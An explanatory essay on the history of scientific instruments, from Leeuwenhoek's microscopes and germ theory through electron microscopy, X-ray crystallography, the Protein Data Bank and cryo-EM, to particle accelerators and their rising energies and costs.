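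The main obstacle to germ theory seems to have been that nobody had a convincing reason to connect microbes with disease, or a way to test the connection. Some people did suggest a connection. In 1658 the Jesuit scholar Athanasius Kircher claimed to have seen tiny worms in plague victims, and other writers linked Leeuwenhoek's animals to disease soon after he described them. But when fellows of the Royal Society asked Leeuwenhoek in 1722 whether the animals caused smallpox, he said no and blamed thickened blood and blocked vessels, as *Antoni van Leeuwenhoek 1723–2023* recounts. In the 1780s the Russian army doctor Danilo Samoilowitz examined plague victims with a microscope and thought he saw worms, but he took them for a sign of plague and not its cause.

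It was reasonable to think that disease produced microbes, since many naturalists believed that microbes arose by themselves in decaying matter. Seeing a microbe in a patient therefore could not show whether it had caused the disease. In 1850 two French doctors saw small rods in the blood of sheep that had died of anthrax, but the cause of the disease remained in dispute for another quarter of a century. Koch then grew the rods outside the body for several generations, watched them form tough spores, and gave mice anthrax by injecting them with what he had grown. The anthrax bacterium is about a micrometre wide and several long, so Leeuwenhoek's best lenses could probably have shown it. But he had no method for growing one kind of microbe on its own, and no theory that gave him a reason to try.

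Doubts about the microscope also made this work harder. After Leeuwenhoek, some observers claimed to see miniature people in sperm, which damaged the instrument's reputation. In his mid-eighteenth-century classification of living things, the Swedish naturalist Carl Linnaeus put microbes among the worms, in a genus called *Chaos*. Xavier Bichat, the French anatomist who founded the study of tissues around 1800, refused to use a microscope. Stronger magnification did not always help. In the 1770s the English surgeon William Hewson established that red blood cells are flattened discs, correcting the Italian Giovanni Della Torre, who had used more powerful lenses in the same type of microscope.

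By 1776, a century after Leeuwenhoek's letter, the microscope had contributed very little to medicine. Discoveries came quickly once researchers could grow, stain and test bacteria. Between 1876 and 1894, they identified the bacteria responsible for anthrax, tuberculosis, cholera, diphtheria and plague. Better lenses also helped, and Koch was an early user of the oil-immersion lenses that Zeiss began selling in the late 1870s. The microscope had made bacteria visible two centuries earlier, but most of these discoveries also depended on methods and tools that other people had to invent.

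### Electron microscopes and viruses

Oil-immersion lenses soon came close to Abbe's limit, so seeing much finer detail required something with a shorter wavelength than visible light. Physicists found in the 1920s that electrons behave as waves. In a typical electron microscope their wavelength is about 0.005 nanometres, roughly 100,000 times shorter than that of green light. A coil's magnetic field can focus electrons, which glass cannot do. In 1931 Ernst Ruska and Max Knoll in Berlin built an instrument with two such coils, but it magnified only about 17 times. By the end of 1933, Ruska had one that showed finer detail than any light microscope.

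Electron microscopes also suffered from spherical aberration. Seventeenth-century makers had limited it by using only a narrow cone of light, and Ruska's successors did much the same with electrons. Physicists didn't build the first practical correctors until the 1990s, but electrons have such short wavelengths that even uncorrected electron microscopes resolved far finer detail than light microscopes.

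Virologists benefited quickly. In 1939 Ruska's brother Helmut and two colleagues published pictures of the tobacco mosaic virus, which appeared as thin rods. Electron microscopes had overtaken light microscopes about six years earlier, and Siemens began selling them in 1939. Scientists had known since the 1890s that something small enough to pass through a filter that stopped bacteria caused the disease in tobacco plants, and in 1935 the American chemist Wendell Stanley had crystallised the virus. Virologists therefore already had a theory, a purified specimen and a question that a picture could answer, none of which Leeuwenhoek had when he found bacteria.

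Biologists took longer to see inside the cell with electron microscopes, because electrons pass through only very thin specimens and the instrument needs a vacuum, in which living cells dry out. Keith Porter, Albert Claude and Ernest Fullam published the first electron microscope picture of a whole cell in 1945, using one that had spread itself thin as it grew. Biologists then had to learn to preserve cells, embed them in plastic and cut slices less than a tenth of a micrometre thick. Once they could, in the early 1950s, they quickly described the folded membranes inside mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy, and the ribosomes, where cells make proteins. Researchers later used electron microscopes to work out the structures of single proteins frozen in ice.

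Light microscopes eventually overcame Abbe's limit as well. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2014* (2014) describes a method that makes only a few scattered dye molecules glow at a time. Each still appears as a blur about 200 nanometres wide, but because the blurs don't overlap, a computer can estimate the centre of each one. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of photons (particles of light) detected, so with 100 photons it is about a tenth of the blur's width. Repeating this for thousands of molecules builds up a detailed picture. In another method, one laser makes the dye glow while a second, ring-shaped beam switches off the glow everywhere except in a tiny spot in the middle. Stefan Hell proposed it with a colleague in 1994 and demonstrated it in 2000.

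## X-ray crystallography: from salt crystals to proteins

Atoms in a solid are a few tenths of a nanometre apart, hundreds of times closer together than the finest detail a conventional light microscope can show. X-rays, which the German physicist Wilhelm Röntgen discovered in 1895, have wavelengths short enough to reveal individual atoms. But no lens can focus them into a picture of atoms, so crystallographers record how a crystal scatters X-rays and calculate the arrangement of its atoms from that. They worked out the structure of table salt within about a year of the first successful experiment, but did not work out the structure of a protein until 1957.

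### Von Laue's experiment and Bragg's law

In 1912 physicists still disagreed about whether X-rays were waves or particles. Early that year Max von Laue, a theorist in Munich, learned from the doctoral student Paul Ewald that crystals were thought to consist of repeating units, with a spacing perhaps 500 to 1,000 times smaller than the wavelength of visible light. When waves pass through a regular grid whose spacing is close to their wavelength, they reinforce one another in some directions and cancel in others. If X-rays were very short waves, a crystal should therefore split a beam of them into many separate beams. Walter Friedrich and Paul Knipping sent X-rays through a crystal that spring, and a regular pattern of spots appeared on their photographic plate.

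According to *Disputed discovery* (2011), von Laue had the idea for the wrong reasons. He seems to have expected the crystal's atoms to give off X-rays that would interfere, but the spots came from the incoming beam. Röntgen had tried crystals in the 1890s without seeing the effect, and von Laue's senior colleagues doubted the plan. No letters or diaries survive to show what he was thinking, so historians depend on later recollections, which conflict.

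William Lawrence Bragg, a 22-year-old researcher in Cambridge, found a simple way to interpret the spots. He treated the crystal as a stack of parallel planes of atoms, a distance d apart, each of which reflects a little of the beam. Suppose the beam strikes the planes at a glancing angle θ. A ray that reflects off the second plane travels further than one that reflects off the first, by d sin θ on the way in and d sin θ on the way out. The two rays reinforce each other only if this extra distance is a whole number n of wavelengths λ:

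nλ = 2d sin θ

For example, X-rays from a copper target have a wavelength of 0.154 nm, and one set of planes in rock salt has a spacing of 0.282 nm. With n = 1, sin θ = 0.154 / 0.564 = 0.273, so θ is about 15.8°. With n = 2 and n = 3, the angles are about 33° and 55°. A fourth reflection would need a sine greater than 1, so these planes give only three.

Crystallographers usually measure θ and calculate d, but to do this they need to know λ, which nobody had measured accurately in 1912. Rock salt solved the problem because its d could be calculated from its density and the masses of its atoms. Each atom takes up 0.0224 cubic nanometres on average, so if the atoms sit at the corners of small cubes, each cube has sides of 0.282 nm. The measured angle then gives λ.

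In *The diffraction of X-rays by crystals*, Bragg (1922) uses a comparison of rock salt (sodium chloride) and potassium chloride to show that the atoms sit at the corners of cubes. Potassium and chlorine atoms scatter X-rays almost equally, so potassium chloride gives the pattern of a simple cubic grid of identical points. Sodium scatters less than chlorine, and rock salt gives a more complicated pattern. Both patterns fit a structure in which the two kinds of atom alternate in every direction. Each atom is then equally far from six neighbours of the other kind, so rock salt contains no separate molecules of sodium chloride.

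*The structure that started it all* (Maynard-Casely, 2014) lists rock salt among the structures Bragg presented in Cambridge on 11 November 1912. Leeds University Library instead dates the breakthrough in solving structures to a paper read on 26 June 1913, which Bragg and his father, William Henry Bragg, followed immediately with the structure of diamond. Both dates fall within little more than a year of von Laue's experiment. Bragg estimated that X-rays had made the smallest visible detail ten thousand times finer in a single step. X-ray crystallography was therefore a domain-opening tool, since no amount of work with a light microscope could have located the atoms in these crystals.

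### The phase problem

A microscope's lens collects the waves that a specimen scatters and recombines them into an image. Crystallographers have no such lens, so they have to recombine the waves by calculation. This requires each wave's strength and its phase, meaning where its crests fall, but a photograph records only the strength.

The picture they want is a map of where the crystal's electrons are, which they build by adding up one wave for each spot. Along a single direction, and leaving out constants, the sum is

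ρ(x) = Σ F cos(2πhx/a − φ)

Here ρ is the density of electrons at position x, a is the distance after which the crystal repeats, and h is a whole number that labels the spot. F is the height of the wave, proportional to the square root of the spot's brightness, and φ is its phase. The photograph gives every F but none of the φ. If each phase could take only two values, thirty spots would allow more than a billion different pictures. In a protein crystal, a phase can take any value from 0° to 360°, and there are thousands of spots.

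The first crystallographers avoided the problem by guessing an arrangement of atoms, calculating how bright each spot should be, and comparing the result with the photograph. Symmetry alone fixes the position of every atom in rock salt, and it leaves only one number to adjust in iron pyrites (Hendrickson 2023, *Facing the phase problem*). For larger molecules, crystallographers often relied on a few heavier atoms, which scatter X-rays strongly enough to give a first estimate of the phases. Using this method and much chemical intuition, Dorothy Hodgkin's group in Oxford worked out the structure of penicillin by 1945 and published the details in 1949.

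James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in Cambridge in 1953 without having to solve the phase problem. They built a model from the known shapes of the molecule's parts and used it to explain X-ray pictures that Rosalind Franklin had taken in London. Guesswork succeeded with such a large molecule because a helix repeats, so a few measurements of its width and spacing rule out most alternatives. The model immediately suggested how cells might copy their genes. A protein such as haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood, has thousands of atoms and no such repeating pattern.

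### Mercury in haemoglobin

Max Perutz began taking X-ray pictures of haemoglobin in Cambridge in 1937. His photographs were excellent, but he could not interpret them. In 1951 Crick, then his research student, told a meeting of leading protein researchers that Perutz's proposed structure was wrong and that their methods had almost no chance of working. According to Pietzsch's *Perspectives*, the one exception Crick allowed was attaching a heavy atom to the molecule without disturbing the rest of the crystal.

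Two years later Perutz read a paper by Austin Riggs of Harvard, which reported that haemoglobin still carried oxygen normally after mercury was added. This suggested that mercury left the molecule's shape unchanged. That summer Perutz photographed crystals with and without mercury and saw small differences in the brightness of the spots.

A single mercury atom makes a visible difference because its 80 electrons scatter X-rays nearly in step, while the waves from thousands of light atoms largely cancel one another. According to a formula of Crick's, reproduced in *Introduction to phasing*, one mercury atom in a protein of 1,000 atoms changes the brightness of the spots by about 25% on average.

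The first step is to locate the mercury. In 1934 Arthur Lindo Patterson had shown how to map the distances between atoms from brightness alone. Such a map of a whole protein is hopelessly crowded, but a map of the differences between the two crystals shows mainly the heavy atoms. Once crystallographers know where the mercury is, they can calculate the strength and phase of the wave it would produce alone. The protein's wave and the mercury's wave add like arrows, so their strengths satisfy

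F(both)² = F(protein)² + F(mercury)² + 2 F(protein) F(mercury) cos Δ

where Δ is the difference between their phases. Suppose a spot has a strength of 16 without mercury and 19 with it, and the mercury alone would give 5. Then 361 = 256 + 25 + 160 cos Δ, so cos Δ is 0.5, and the protein's wave is either 60° ahead of the mercury's or 60° behind. A second crystal, with a heavy atom in a different place, gives another pair of candidates, and only the true phase appears in both pairs. Crystallographers repeat this for every spot.

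Perutz expected to finish within a year but needed about six. John Kendrew, a colleague in Cambridge, applied the method to myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle and is a quarter the size of haemoglobin. He had a rough three-dimensional structure in 1957 and a much sharper one in 1959. *Structure of haemoglobin*, with Perutz's first rough structure, appeared in *Nature* in February 1960.

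### Why proteins took over forty years

The phase problem caused only part of the lag. Bernal and Hodgkin took the first sharp pictures of a protein crystal only in 1934, by keeping the crystal wet. Chemists also had to find suitable crystals. Kendrew (1962), in *Myoglobin and the structure of proteins*, describes searching through the animal kingdom before settling on sperm whale myoglobin from Peru or the Antarctic. Myoglobin lacks the chemical groups to which Perutz had attached mercury, and no theory predicted what would work instead. Kendrew's team tried several hundred substances to find two or three that bound in the right way.

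A sharper picture also requires far more measurements. Doubling the resolution takes eight times as many spots, because the spots fill a sphere with twice the radius. Kendrew used 400 spots for the 1957 map, which had a resolution of 0.6 nm and showed only the rough path of the protein chain. The 1959 map had a resolution of 0.2 nm and used nearly 10,000 spots. To make it, his team measured about a quarter of a million spots on photographs of different crystals.

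Adding up the waves for the 1959 map took about 12 hours on EDSAC II, a very fast computer for its time. Perutz (1962), in *X-ray analysis of haemoglobin*, puts the work at about five billion additions and subtractions. A clerk doing one a second without a break would need nearly 160 years. By the strict definition, the computer only sped up work that people could have done by hand, but Perutz thought the result would have been impossible without it.

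Crystallographers might have tried heavy atoms on proteins sooner, but they would probably have gained little. *A history of experimental phasing in macromolecular crystallography* (Isaacs, 2016) traces the technique to studies of much simpler crystals published in 1927 and 1937. A two-dimensional projection of a protein needed few spots, but so many atoms overlapped in it that it revealed almost nothing. Even in 1955, according to Kendrew, no computer could have handled all 25,000 spots from myoglobin. Protein chemists also needed time to work out the order of the amino acids in myoglobin's chain, which helped Kendrew's team identify parts of the map. Perutz and Kendrew had steady public and charitable funding for this work, which few projects would have kept after so long without a result.

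### From one career to a few weeks

The Protein Data Bank, a free public archive, opened in 1971 with seven protein structures, according to *Protein Data Bank (PDB) Archive*. RCSB PDB, the American centre that helps run the archive, counts later additions in *PDB Statistics*, with separate figures for X-ray crystallography and electron microscopy. The totals in the table's last row come from the centre's *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management*, which covers all of 2025.

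| Year | Structures in archive | Released that year | By X-rays | By electron microscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 69 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 1990 | 507 | 142 | 135 | 0 |
| 2000 | 13,583 | 2,624 | 2,236 | 14 |
| 2010 | 69,486 | 7,742 | 7,156 | 57 |
| 2015 | 114,295 | 9,243 | 8,577 | 216 |
| 2020 | 172,815 | 14,006 | 11,194 | 2,386 |
| 2025 | 247,287 | 17,589 | 10,083 | 7,240 |

In March 2026 the total reached 250,441, as wwPDB (2026), the international partnership behind the archive, announced.

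Crystallographers sped up less around 1990 than the number of released structures suggests. Depositing a structure was voluntary at first, and journals began to require it only after the profession published guidelines in 1989. The number of X-ray structures released more than tripled between 1992 and 1993, from 181 to 622, probably more because of these rules than because of any sudden technical advance. But the rules cannot explain a further sixteenfold rise by 2025.

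Berman and Burley (2025) describe in *Protein Data Bank (PDB)* what made the work faster. Biologists learned to make large amounts of a chosen protein in bacteria, so they no longer depended on natural sources such as whale meat. Robots took over the tedious search for conditions in which a protein crystallises. Detectors improved, and synchrotrons, ring-shaped machines that grew out of particle physics, supplied much more intense X-rays. Nine experimental stations at ALS, a synchrotron in California, have contributed more than 10,000 structures.

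Synchrotrons also made the phase problem easier because researchers can adjust the wavelength of the X-rays. Atoms of each element scatter X-rays differently near certain characteristic wavelengths, so researchers can take pictures of one crystal at several wavelengths instead of preparing several crystals with different heavy atoms. From 1990 they could also produce proteins with selenium built in, which is suitable for this method. Kendrew had said in 1962 that a general way of adding heavy atoms would do more than anything else to open up the field.

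Determining the structure of a smaller protein now takes days or weeks instead of years. Costs are harder to trace. Berman and Burley estimate that replacing the 214,070 structures the archive held in 2023 would cost about $21 billion, or nearly $100,000 each. That average covers both routine and very difficult proteins, and it doesn't show how much cheaper the work became.

The archive is another reason for the speed. If a new protein resembles one whose structure is already known, crystallographers can use the known structure to make a first estimate of the phases. They now solve more than 90% of new X-ray structures this way, starting from either an archived structure or a computer prediction. Each solved structure makes some later ones easier to solve, much as AI speeds up AI research. But Subramaniam, Kühlbrandt and Henderson (2026), in *Cryo-EM*, found that the yearly number of new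 X-ray structures grew exponentially from 1985 to 1995 and roughly linearly until 2015, then levelled off at about 10,000. This may be partly because researchers moved on to harder proteins, so the plateau does not prove that the technique stopped improving.

### New structures, familiar shapes

As more structures were solved, a smaller share of them revealed something new. Proteins fold into a limited range of overall shapes, called folds, and many proteins that look unrelated share one. In 1990, about half of newly solved proteins with no recognisable relative in the archive had a new fold. By 2000, fewer than a quarter did, according to studies reviewed in *An assessment of the amount of untapped fold level novelty*.

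The US National Institutes of Health launched the Protein Structure Initiative in 2000 to find more of the missing shapes. Its centres chose unfamiliar proteins from genome data and automated every step from making the protein to solving its structure. By the end of its second phase, the initiative had produced over 4,800 structures. *Structural genomics and the Protein Data Bank* classes 85% of them as unique, because their amino-acid sequences differed substantially from those of proteins with known structures.

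Researchers had hoped that about 40% of the programme's protein domains (parts that fold on their own) would belong to a new fold or a new superfamily, a broad group of related proteins. A 2006 analysis found that only 16% did, though this was four times the 4% found at other laboratories. The shortfall may mean that few folds remain to be discovered, but it may also be because researchers had sampled some branches of life much more than others.

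The number of structures released each year rose 38-fold, from 142 in 1990 to 5,334 in 2005. If about 4% of the 2005 structures revealed a new fold or superfamily, there were only around 210 such discoveries that year. Discoveries would have grown at least as fast as releases only if there had been fewer than six in 1990, which seems unlikely.

In Japan, the Protein 3000 project produced 3,199 structures and covered 1,192 new protein families, twice as many as the American programme by the same measure. Yet the structures had little immediate impact, partly because nobody knew what many of the proteins did. *The evolution of structural genomics* also reports that Protein 3000 was the most expensive life-science project the Japanese government had funded until then, and that critics objected to how the funds were distributed.

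A structure can be useful without having a new fold. Chemists designing a drug may solve the same protein dozens of times, each time with a different candidate molecule attached, to see which fits best. The archive has more than 700 structures of one HIV enzyme, and such work contributed to ten drugs that block it. Berman and Burley also report that the archive contained structures for the targets of about 88% of the 171 small-molecule drugs that American regulators approved from 2010 to 2018, and that developers used structures to design over 70% of the drugs. Both work for the data bank, and some of those drugs might have succeeded without a structure. Even so, the design figure is better evidence of usefulness than the number of structures. By January 2023, about a quarter of the structures in the archive had never been cited, partly because some had no published paper.

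### Proteins that would not crystallise

X-ray crystallography requires a crystal, and many large or flexible protein assemblies do not crystallize well. Cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM) does not need one. Researchers freeze many copies of a molecule in a thin film of water, so quickly that no ice crystals form. The copies are trapped at different angles. An electron microscope photographs hundreds of thousands of them, and a computer works out the angle of each and combines the faint images into a three-dimensional map. Cryo-EM has no phase problem because the microscope's magnetic lenses recombine the waves.

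Richard Henderson and Nigel Unwin obtained a rough protein structure by electron microscopy in 1975, and Henderson's team reached near-atomic detail in 1990, but both efforts used thin crystals. Cryo-EM became widely useful only after about 2013, when much better electron detectors and image-processing software became available. Yearly releases of cryo-EM structures rose from 119 in 2013 to 7,240 in 2025, about 41% a year. Releases of X-ray structures grew at a similar pace, about 44% a year, between 1985 and 1995.

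Cryo-EM accounts for more than four-fifths of the increase in yearly releases between 2015 and 2025. *A discussion of cryo-EM terminology* projects that cryo-EM will match X-ray crystallography at the end of 2026 or in 2027. As with radio telescopes, growth continued because a new technology took over when the old one levelled off.

The new structures also include molecules that crystallographers could hardly study. Subramaniam and colleagues report more than ten times as many cryo-EM structures as X-ray structures for natural protein complexes embedded in cell membranes. X-rays still have the advantage for small proteins, because it is hard to compute which way a small, faint molecule is facing in a cryo-EM image. Proteins below 50 kilodaltons, a little less than the mass of haemoglobin, make up less than 2% of the maps in the electron microscopy archive.

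### Opening a domain, then speeding up work

X-ray crystallography first opened a new domain, and most later improvements sped up the work. A robot that sets up crystals does only what Kendrew's assistants could have done by hand. The distinction is weaker for the largest structures. The most cited structure in the archive, from 1997, shows how DNA winds around proteins in the cell nucleus. Researchers first solved the structure of the ribosome, the large assembly that makes proteins, in 2000. Neither project would have been realistic with the film, X-ray tubes and computers of 1960, so faster work eventually opened new domains too.

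The early phase produced more new understanding per structure. The structure of rock salt changed how chemists thought about solids, and the structure of DNA changed genetics, although Watson and Crick didn't solve a crystal structure in the usual sense. Perutz found that the oxygen-binding parts of haemoglobin were surprisingly far apart, and that parts of the molecule shifted when it took up oxygen. These findings gave biochemists a physical way to explain how one part of a protein affects another.

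But the later phase probably mattered more for biology. In the early 1980s the archive gained about 20 structures a year. At that pace, it would have added about 800 over the next forty years, fewer than it now receives in three weeks. A few hundred well-chosen structures might have established most of the general principles, but chemists could not have routinely compared drug candidates, and developers would have had far too few examples to train AI systems that predict protein structures. For most biologists, the benefit was being able to look up a protein's structure instead of spending years trying to solve it.

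## Particle accelerators: higher energies, new particles and rising costs

X-rays can show where the atoms in a crystal are, but their wavelengths are far too long to show anything inside an atom's nucleus, which is at least 10,000 times smaller than the atom. To study the nucleus and its parts, physicists use accelerators to make particles collide at high speed, then examine what comes out. Lawrence's first working accelerator was small enough to hold in one hand, and the largest today fills a tunnel 27 kilometres long.

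### Why smaller distances need more energy

Moving particles behave like waves, as the builders of electron microscopes knew, and the wavelength shrinks as the particle gains energy. For a particle travelling at nearly the speed of light, the wavelength is

λ = hc / E

where h is Planck's constant, c is the speed of light and E is the particle's energy. Physicists measure E in electronvolts (eV), the energy an electron gains by crossing one volt. At one billion electronvolts (1 GeV), λ is about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres, roughly the size of a proton. Detail a thousand times finer takes a thousand times the energy. Rossi (2019), in *Particle accelerators*, puts the finest resolution so far at about 10⁻²⁰ metres.

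High-energy collisions can also create new particles. By Einstein's E = mc², a collision can create a particle only if it supplies at least the energy equivalent of the particle's mass. The Higgs boson has about 133 times the mass of a proton, equivalent to about 125 GeV, so collisions with less energy cannot produce one, however many there are. In that sense, each large rise in accelerator energy can open a new domain to study.

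### High voltage in Cambridge, repeated pushes in Berkeley

Before 1930, physicists who wanted fast particles relied mainly on radioactive materials. John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, at the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, built a machine that charged a set of capacitors side by side and then connected them end to end, so their voltages added up to several hundred thousand volts. In April 1932 they fired protons at lithium and split its nuclei in two. But a machine that accelerates a particle in a single pass needs the full voltage at once. *Accelerators and detectors* (Panofsky and Breidenbach, 1999) puts the practical limit of this approach at about 10 million electronvolts.

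Ernest Lawrence, in Berkeley, California, used a small voltage many times over. A magnetic field B pushes a particle of charge q and speed v sideways with a force qvB, which bends its path into a circle of radius mv/qB, where m is the particle's mass. A faster particle travels round a larger circle, and the two effects cancel exactly: the time per lap is 2πm/qB, whatever the speed. The number of laps per second is therefore

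f = qB / 2πm

In a magnetic field of one tesla, a proton makes about 15 million laps a second, whether it is moving slowly near the centre or quickly near the edge. Lawrence's cyclotron applied an alternating voltage of fixed frequency across the gap between two hollow electrodes. The voltage reversed every half-lap, so it pushed the particle forwards at every crossing, and a single gap could accelerate it as much as dozens of separate gaps would.

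Lawrence and his student M. Stanley Livingston first succeeded in January 1931, when they accelerated hydrogen ions to 80,000 electronvolts using 1,800 volts, according to AIP's *The First Cyclotron*. This takes at least 44 crossings of the accelerating gap, or 22 laps. By August, an 11-inch cyclotron had passed a million electronvolts (Berkeley Lab, 2001).

Lawrence therefore had the more energetic beam eight months before Cockcroft and Walton split the nucleus with a weaker one. Cockcroft knew of the theorist George Gamow's 1928 calculation that particles sometimes pass through the electrical barrier around a nucleus without enough energy to climb over it. The Cambridge pair also had a way to detect split nuclei, while Lawrence's team was busy improving its machine and had no detectors ready.

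### What cosmic rays found first

Physicists also had a free source of fast particles in cosmic rays, which reach the Earth from space and produce showers of other particles when they strike the atmosphere. Carl Anderson found the positron, the electron's antiparticle, in cosmic rays in 1932, and he and Seth Neddermeyer found the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, in 1936. In 1947 physicists in Britain found the pion and the first "strange" particles, also in cosmic rays. Berkeley's 184-inch cyclotron had probably been making pions since late 1946, but nobody detected them there until 1948, when César Lattes arrived with the photographic technique that had detected them in cosmic rays.

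Cosmic rays still reach higher energies than any accelerator. The most energetic ones hit the air with about 30 times the collision energy of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the 27-kilometre ring at CERN, Europe's particle physics laboratory near Geneva. But only about one of these falls on each square kilometre per century, while accelerators supply enormous numbers of particles of a chosen kind and energy. Accelerators only made existing research on the pion easier, but they were necessary for finding the Higgs boson, which appears in roughly one in a billion LHC collisions, too rarely for any cosmic-ray detector to have been enough.

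### Why colliders replaced fixed targets

Early accelerators fired their beams at a stationary target, which wastes most of the energy. Momentum has to be conserved, so whatever comes out of the collision must keep moving forwards, and the energy of that motion cannot go into making new particles. At high beam energies, the usable energy is approximately

E(usable) = √(2 × E(beam) × mc²)

where mc² is the energy equivalent of the stationary particle's mass, 0.938 GeV for a proton. A 7,000 GeV proton striking a proton at rest yields √(2 × 7,000 × 0.938), or about 115 GeV. If two 7,000 GeV protons meet head-on, their momenta cancel and all 14,000 GeV is available. To match that with a stationary target, the beam would need about 100 million GeV, some 15,000 times as much.

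The extra beam energy needed to hit a stationary target was manageable at low energies. Making an antiproton from two protons requires a collision energy of at least four proton masses, or 3.75 GeV, because a new proton must appear with it and the original two survive. With a stationary target, the beam must carry 5.6 GeV of kinetic energy. The Bevatron in Berkeley could supply just over 6 GeV, and Emilio Segrè and Owen Chamberlain used it to find the antiproton in 1955.

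Rolf Widerøe, a Norwegian engineer, filed a patent for colliding beams in 1943, but nobody operated a collider until the early 1960s. Colliding beams is difficult because a beam is far less dense than a block of metal, so nearly all the particles miss each other. Shiltsev and Zimmermann report in *Modern and Future Colliders* (2020) that luminosity, which determines how often collisions happen, improved more than a millionfold over fifty years.

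Choosing between protons and electrons also involves a trade-off. A proton is a bundle of quarks and gluons that share its energy, so Panofsky and Breidenbach divide the energy of proton colliders by six to ten when comparing them with electron colliders. Electrons have no known parts, but they radiate energy when they turn, and the loss per lap rises with the fourth power of their energy.

### The Livingston plot

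In 1954 Livingston published a graph of record accelerator energies by year, with each step up the vertical axis marking a tenfold increase. The records lay close to a straight line, which on such a graph means exponential growth. Symmetry's *Livingston plot* puts the growth at tenfold every six years.

*New Particle Acceleration Techniques* (Sessler, 1988) points out that the exponential curve traces the highest energy reached by any design, while the curve for each individual design flattened. The cyclotron was limited by relativity. A particle close to the speed of light behaves as if it were heavier, so the frequency f at which it circles falls and it drops out of step with the voltage. For a proton, f has already fallen by 2% at 20 million electronvolts. Vladimir Veksler and Edwin McMillan independently solved this in 1944–45 by showing that if the machine's frequency or magnetic field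 changes as the particles speed up, those that arrive slightly early or late get a push that brings them back into step. Around 1950 physicists found that magnets that alternately squeeze and spread a beam keep it narrow overall, which allowed much smaller magnets. Colliding beams and superconducting magnets followed.

Each of these was a new principle, yet record performance rose smoothly. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2020) looked for sudden jumps and found none equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

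Livingston plots usually show the beam energy needed to produce the same collision with a stationary target. This makes colliders' progress look faster, because that energy grows with the square of the collision energy. A tenfold rise every six years on that scale is a tenfold rise every twelve years in usable collision energy. Shiltsev and Zimmermann find that the collision energy of colliders rose about tenfold per decade until the early 1990s. Growth then slowed sharply. The Tevatron, near Chicago, opened in 1987 and reached 1,960 GeV. The LHC started up about 22 years later and has reached about seven times that energy, whereas the earlier growth rate would have produced a nearly 160-fold increase.

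Physics may have progressed only steadily even in the decades when collider energies grew quickly. *Prospects for Colliders and Collider Physics to the 1 PeV Energy Scale* argues that a collider's reach should be measured by the logarithm of its energy, so that going from 10 to 100 GeV counts for as much as going from 100 to 1,000. On this view, exponential growth in energy produces a constant rate of progress. Telescopes may have followed the same pattern.

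### From the antiproton to the Higgs boson

The famous discoveries came soon after the machines that made them possible. The dates come mainly from Shiltsev and Zimmermann's list of colliders, Rivkin's *Nobel Prizes and Accelerators*, and Zimmermann's *Future Colliders for Particle Physics* (2018).

| Found | Particle | Accelerator | Years after it opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Antiproton | Bevatron, Berkeley | 1 |
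| 1974 | J/psi, which contains charm quarks | SPEAR, Stanford | 2 |
| 1983 | W and Z, which carry the weak force | Proton–antiproton collider, CERN | 2 |
| 1995 | Top quark | Tevatron, near Chicago | 8 |
| 2012 | Higgs boson | LHC, CERN | 3 |

The J/psi is a partial exception. Samuel Ting's team used a fixed-target accelerator at Brookhaven, New York, that was already 14 years old, and found the particle at the same time as the Stanford group. The short lags also leave out the years of planning. CERN's member states approved the LHC in 1994, 15 years before it began operating.

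### Counting accelerators in Nobel Prizes

Enzo Haussecker and Alexander Chao, of the SLAC laboratory at Stanford, tried to measure how much accelerators have contributed to physics. In a 2010 report for the ICFA Beam Dynamics Newsletter, they collected 331 documents about the Nobel Prizes in Physics from 1939 to 2009, such as the laureates' papers and Nobel lectures. They counted a laureate as influenced by accelerators if the laureate had written or co-written a document that explicitly cited accelerator physics or equipment as contributing directly to the winning research.

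By this rule, accelerators influenced 39 of 141 laureates and 24 of 85 separate pieces of prizewinning research, or 28% of each. Research influenced by accelerators won a prize in 23 of the 67 years from 1943 to 2009, an average of once every 2.9 years. The prizes were unevenly spread, with long gaps after 1968 and 1995.

Haussecker and Chao count very different things as "influence". They include Maria Goeppert Mayer because she used cyclotron measurements to work out which nuclei are especially stable, but not Hans Jensen, who shared her prize for explaining the same pattern. They include Wolfgang Paul because his idea for trapping ions grew partly out of accelerator physics, and Ernst Ruska for the electron microscope. Their coding is also not quite consistent. They exclude Gerard 't Hooft, whose theory was merely confirmed by accelerators, but include Makoto Kobayashi and Toshihide Maskawa,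 whose 1973 theory was also confirmed by accelerators decades later. The laureates developed an accelerator or used one for the winning experiment in only about half of the 24 cases. Counting only those cases would reduce the share to roughly 14%.

Both figures are large for one family of instruments, but neither measures how much accelerators sped up discovery. The study can't show which prizes physicists would have won without accelerators, or what they would have discovered if the money and talent had gone elsewhere. Chao wrote in an accompanying letter that the project grew out of a feeling that accelerator science lacked recognition.

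### Hospitals and light sources

Chao expected the next wave of prizes to come from X-rays and other light made by accelerators. Electrons lose energy as radiation when their path bends, which is a nuisance to particle physicists. But the radiation includes very intense X-rays, and laboratories began building rings just to produce them. These are the synchrotrons that protein crystallographers use. Shiltsev and Zimmermann credit such light sources with an important part in five Nobel-winning achievements in chemistry and biology between 1997 and 2012.

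Medicine benefited even earlier, from the new radioactive isotopes that Berkeley's cyclotrons produced. Doctors used them to trace and treat disease, and Berkeley Lab credits the cyclotrons with the birth of nuclear medicine. Hospitals later adopted small linear accelerators to treat cancer with X-rays. Most accelerators are not used to find new particles. More than 17,000 were running worldwide by about 2009, according to Symmetry, while only 31 colliders had ever operated by 2019.

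### From sealing wax to billions of francs

Lawrence's prototype was made of bronze and sealing wax and needed a kitchen chair and a clothes tree to operate, according to APS's *June 1931*. Popular accounts say it cost about $25. Lawrence Radiation Laboratory's *LRL Accelerators, The 184-Inch Synchrocyclotron* reports that Lawrence had raised $1,225,000 for the 184-inch machine by August 1940. The LHC cost about 6.5 billion Swiss francs, even though it reused an existing tunnel and the older accelerators that feed it.

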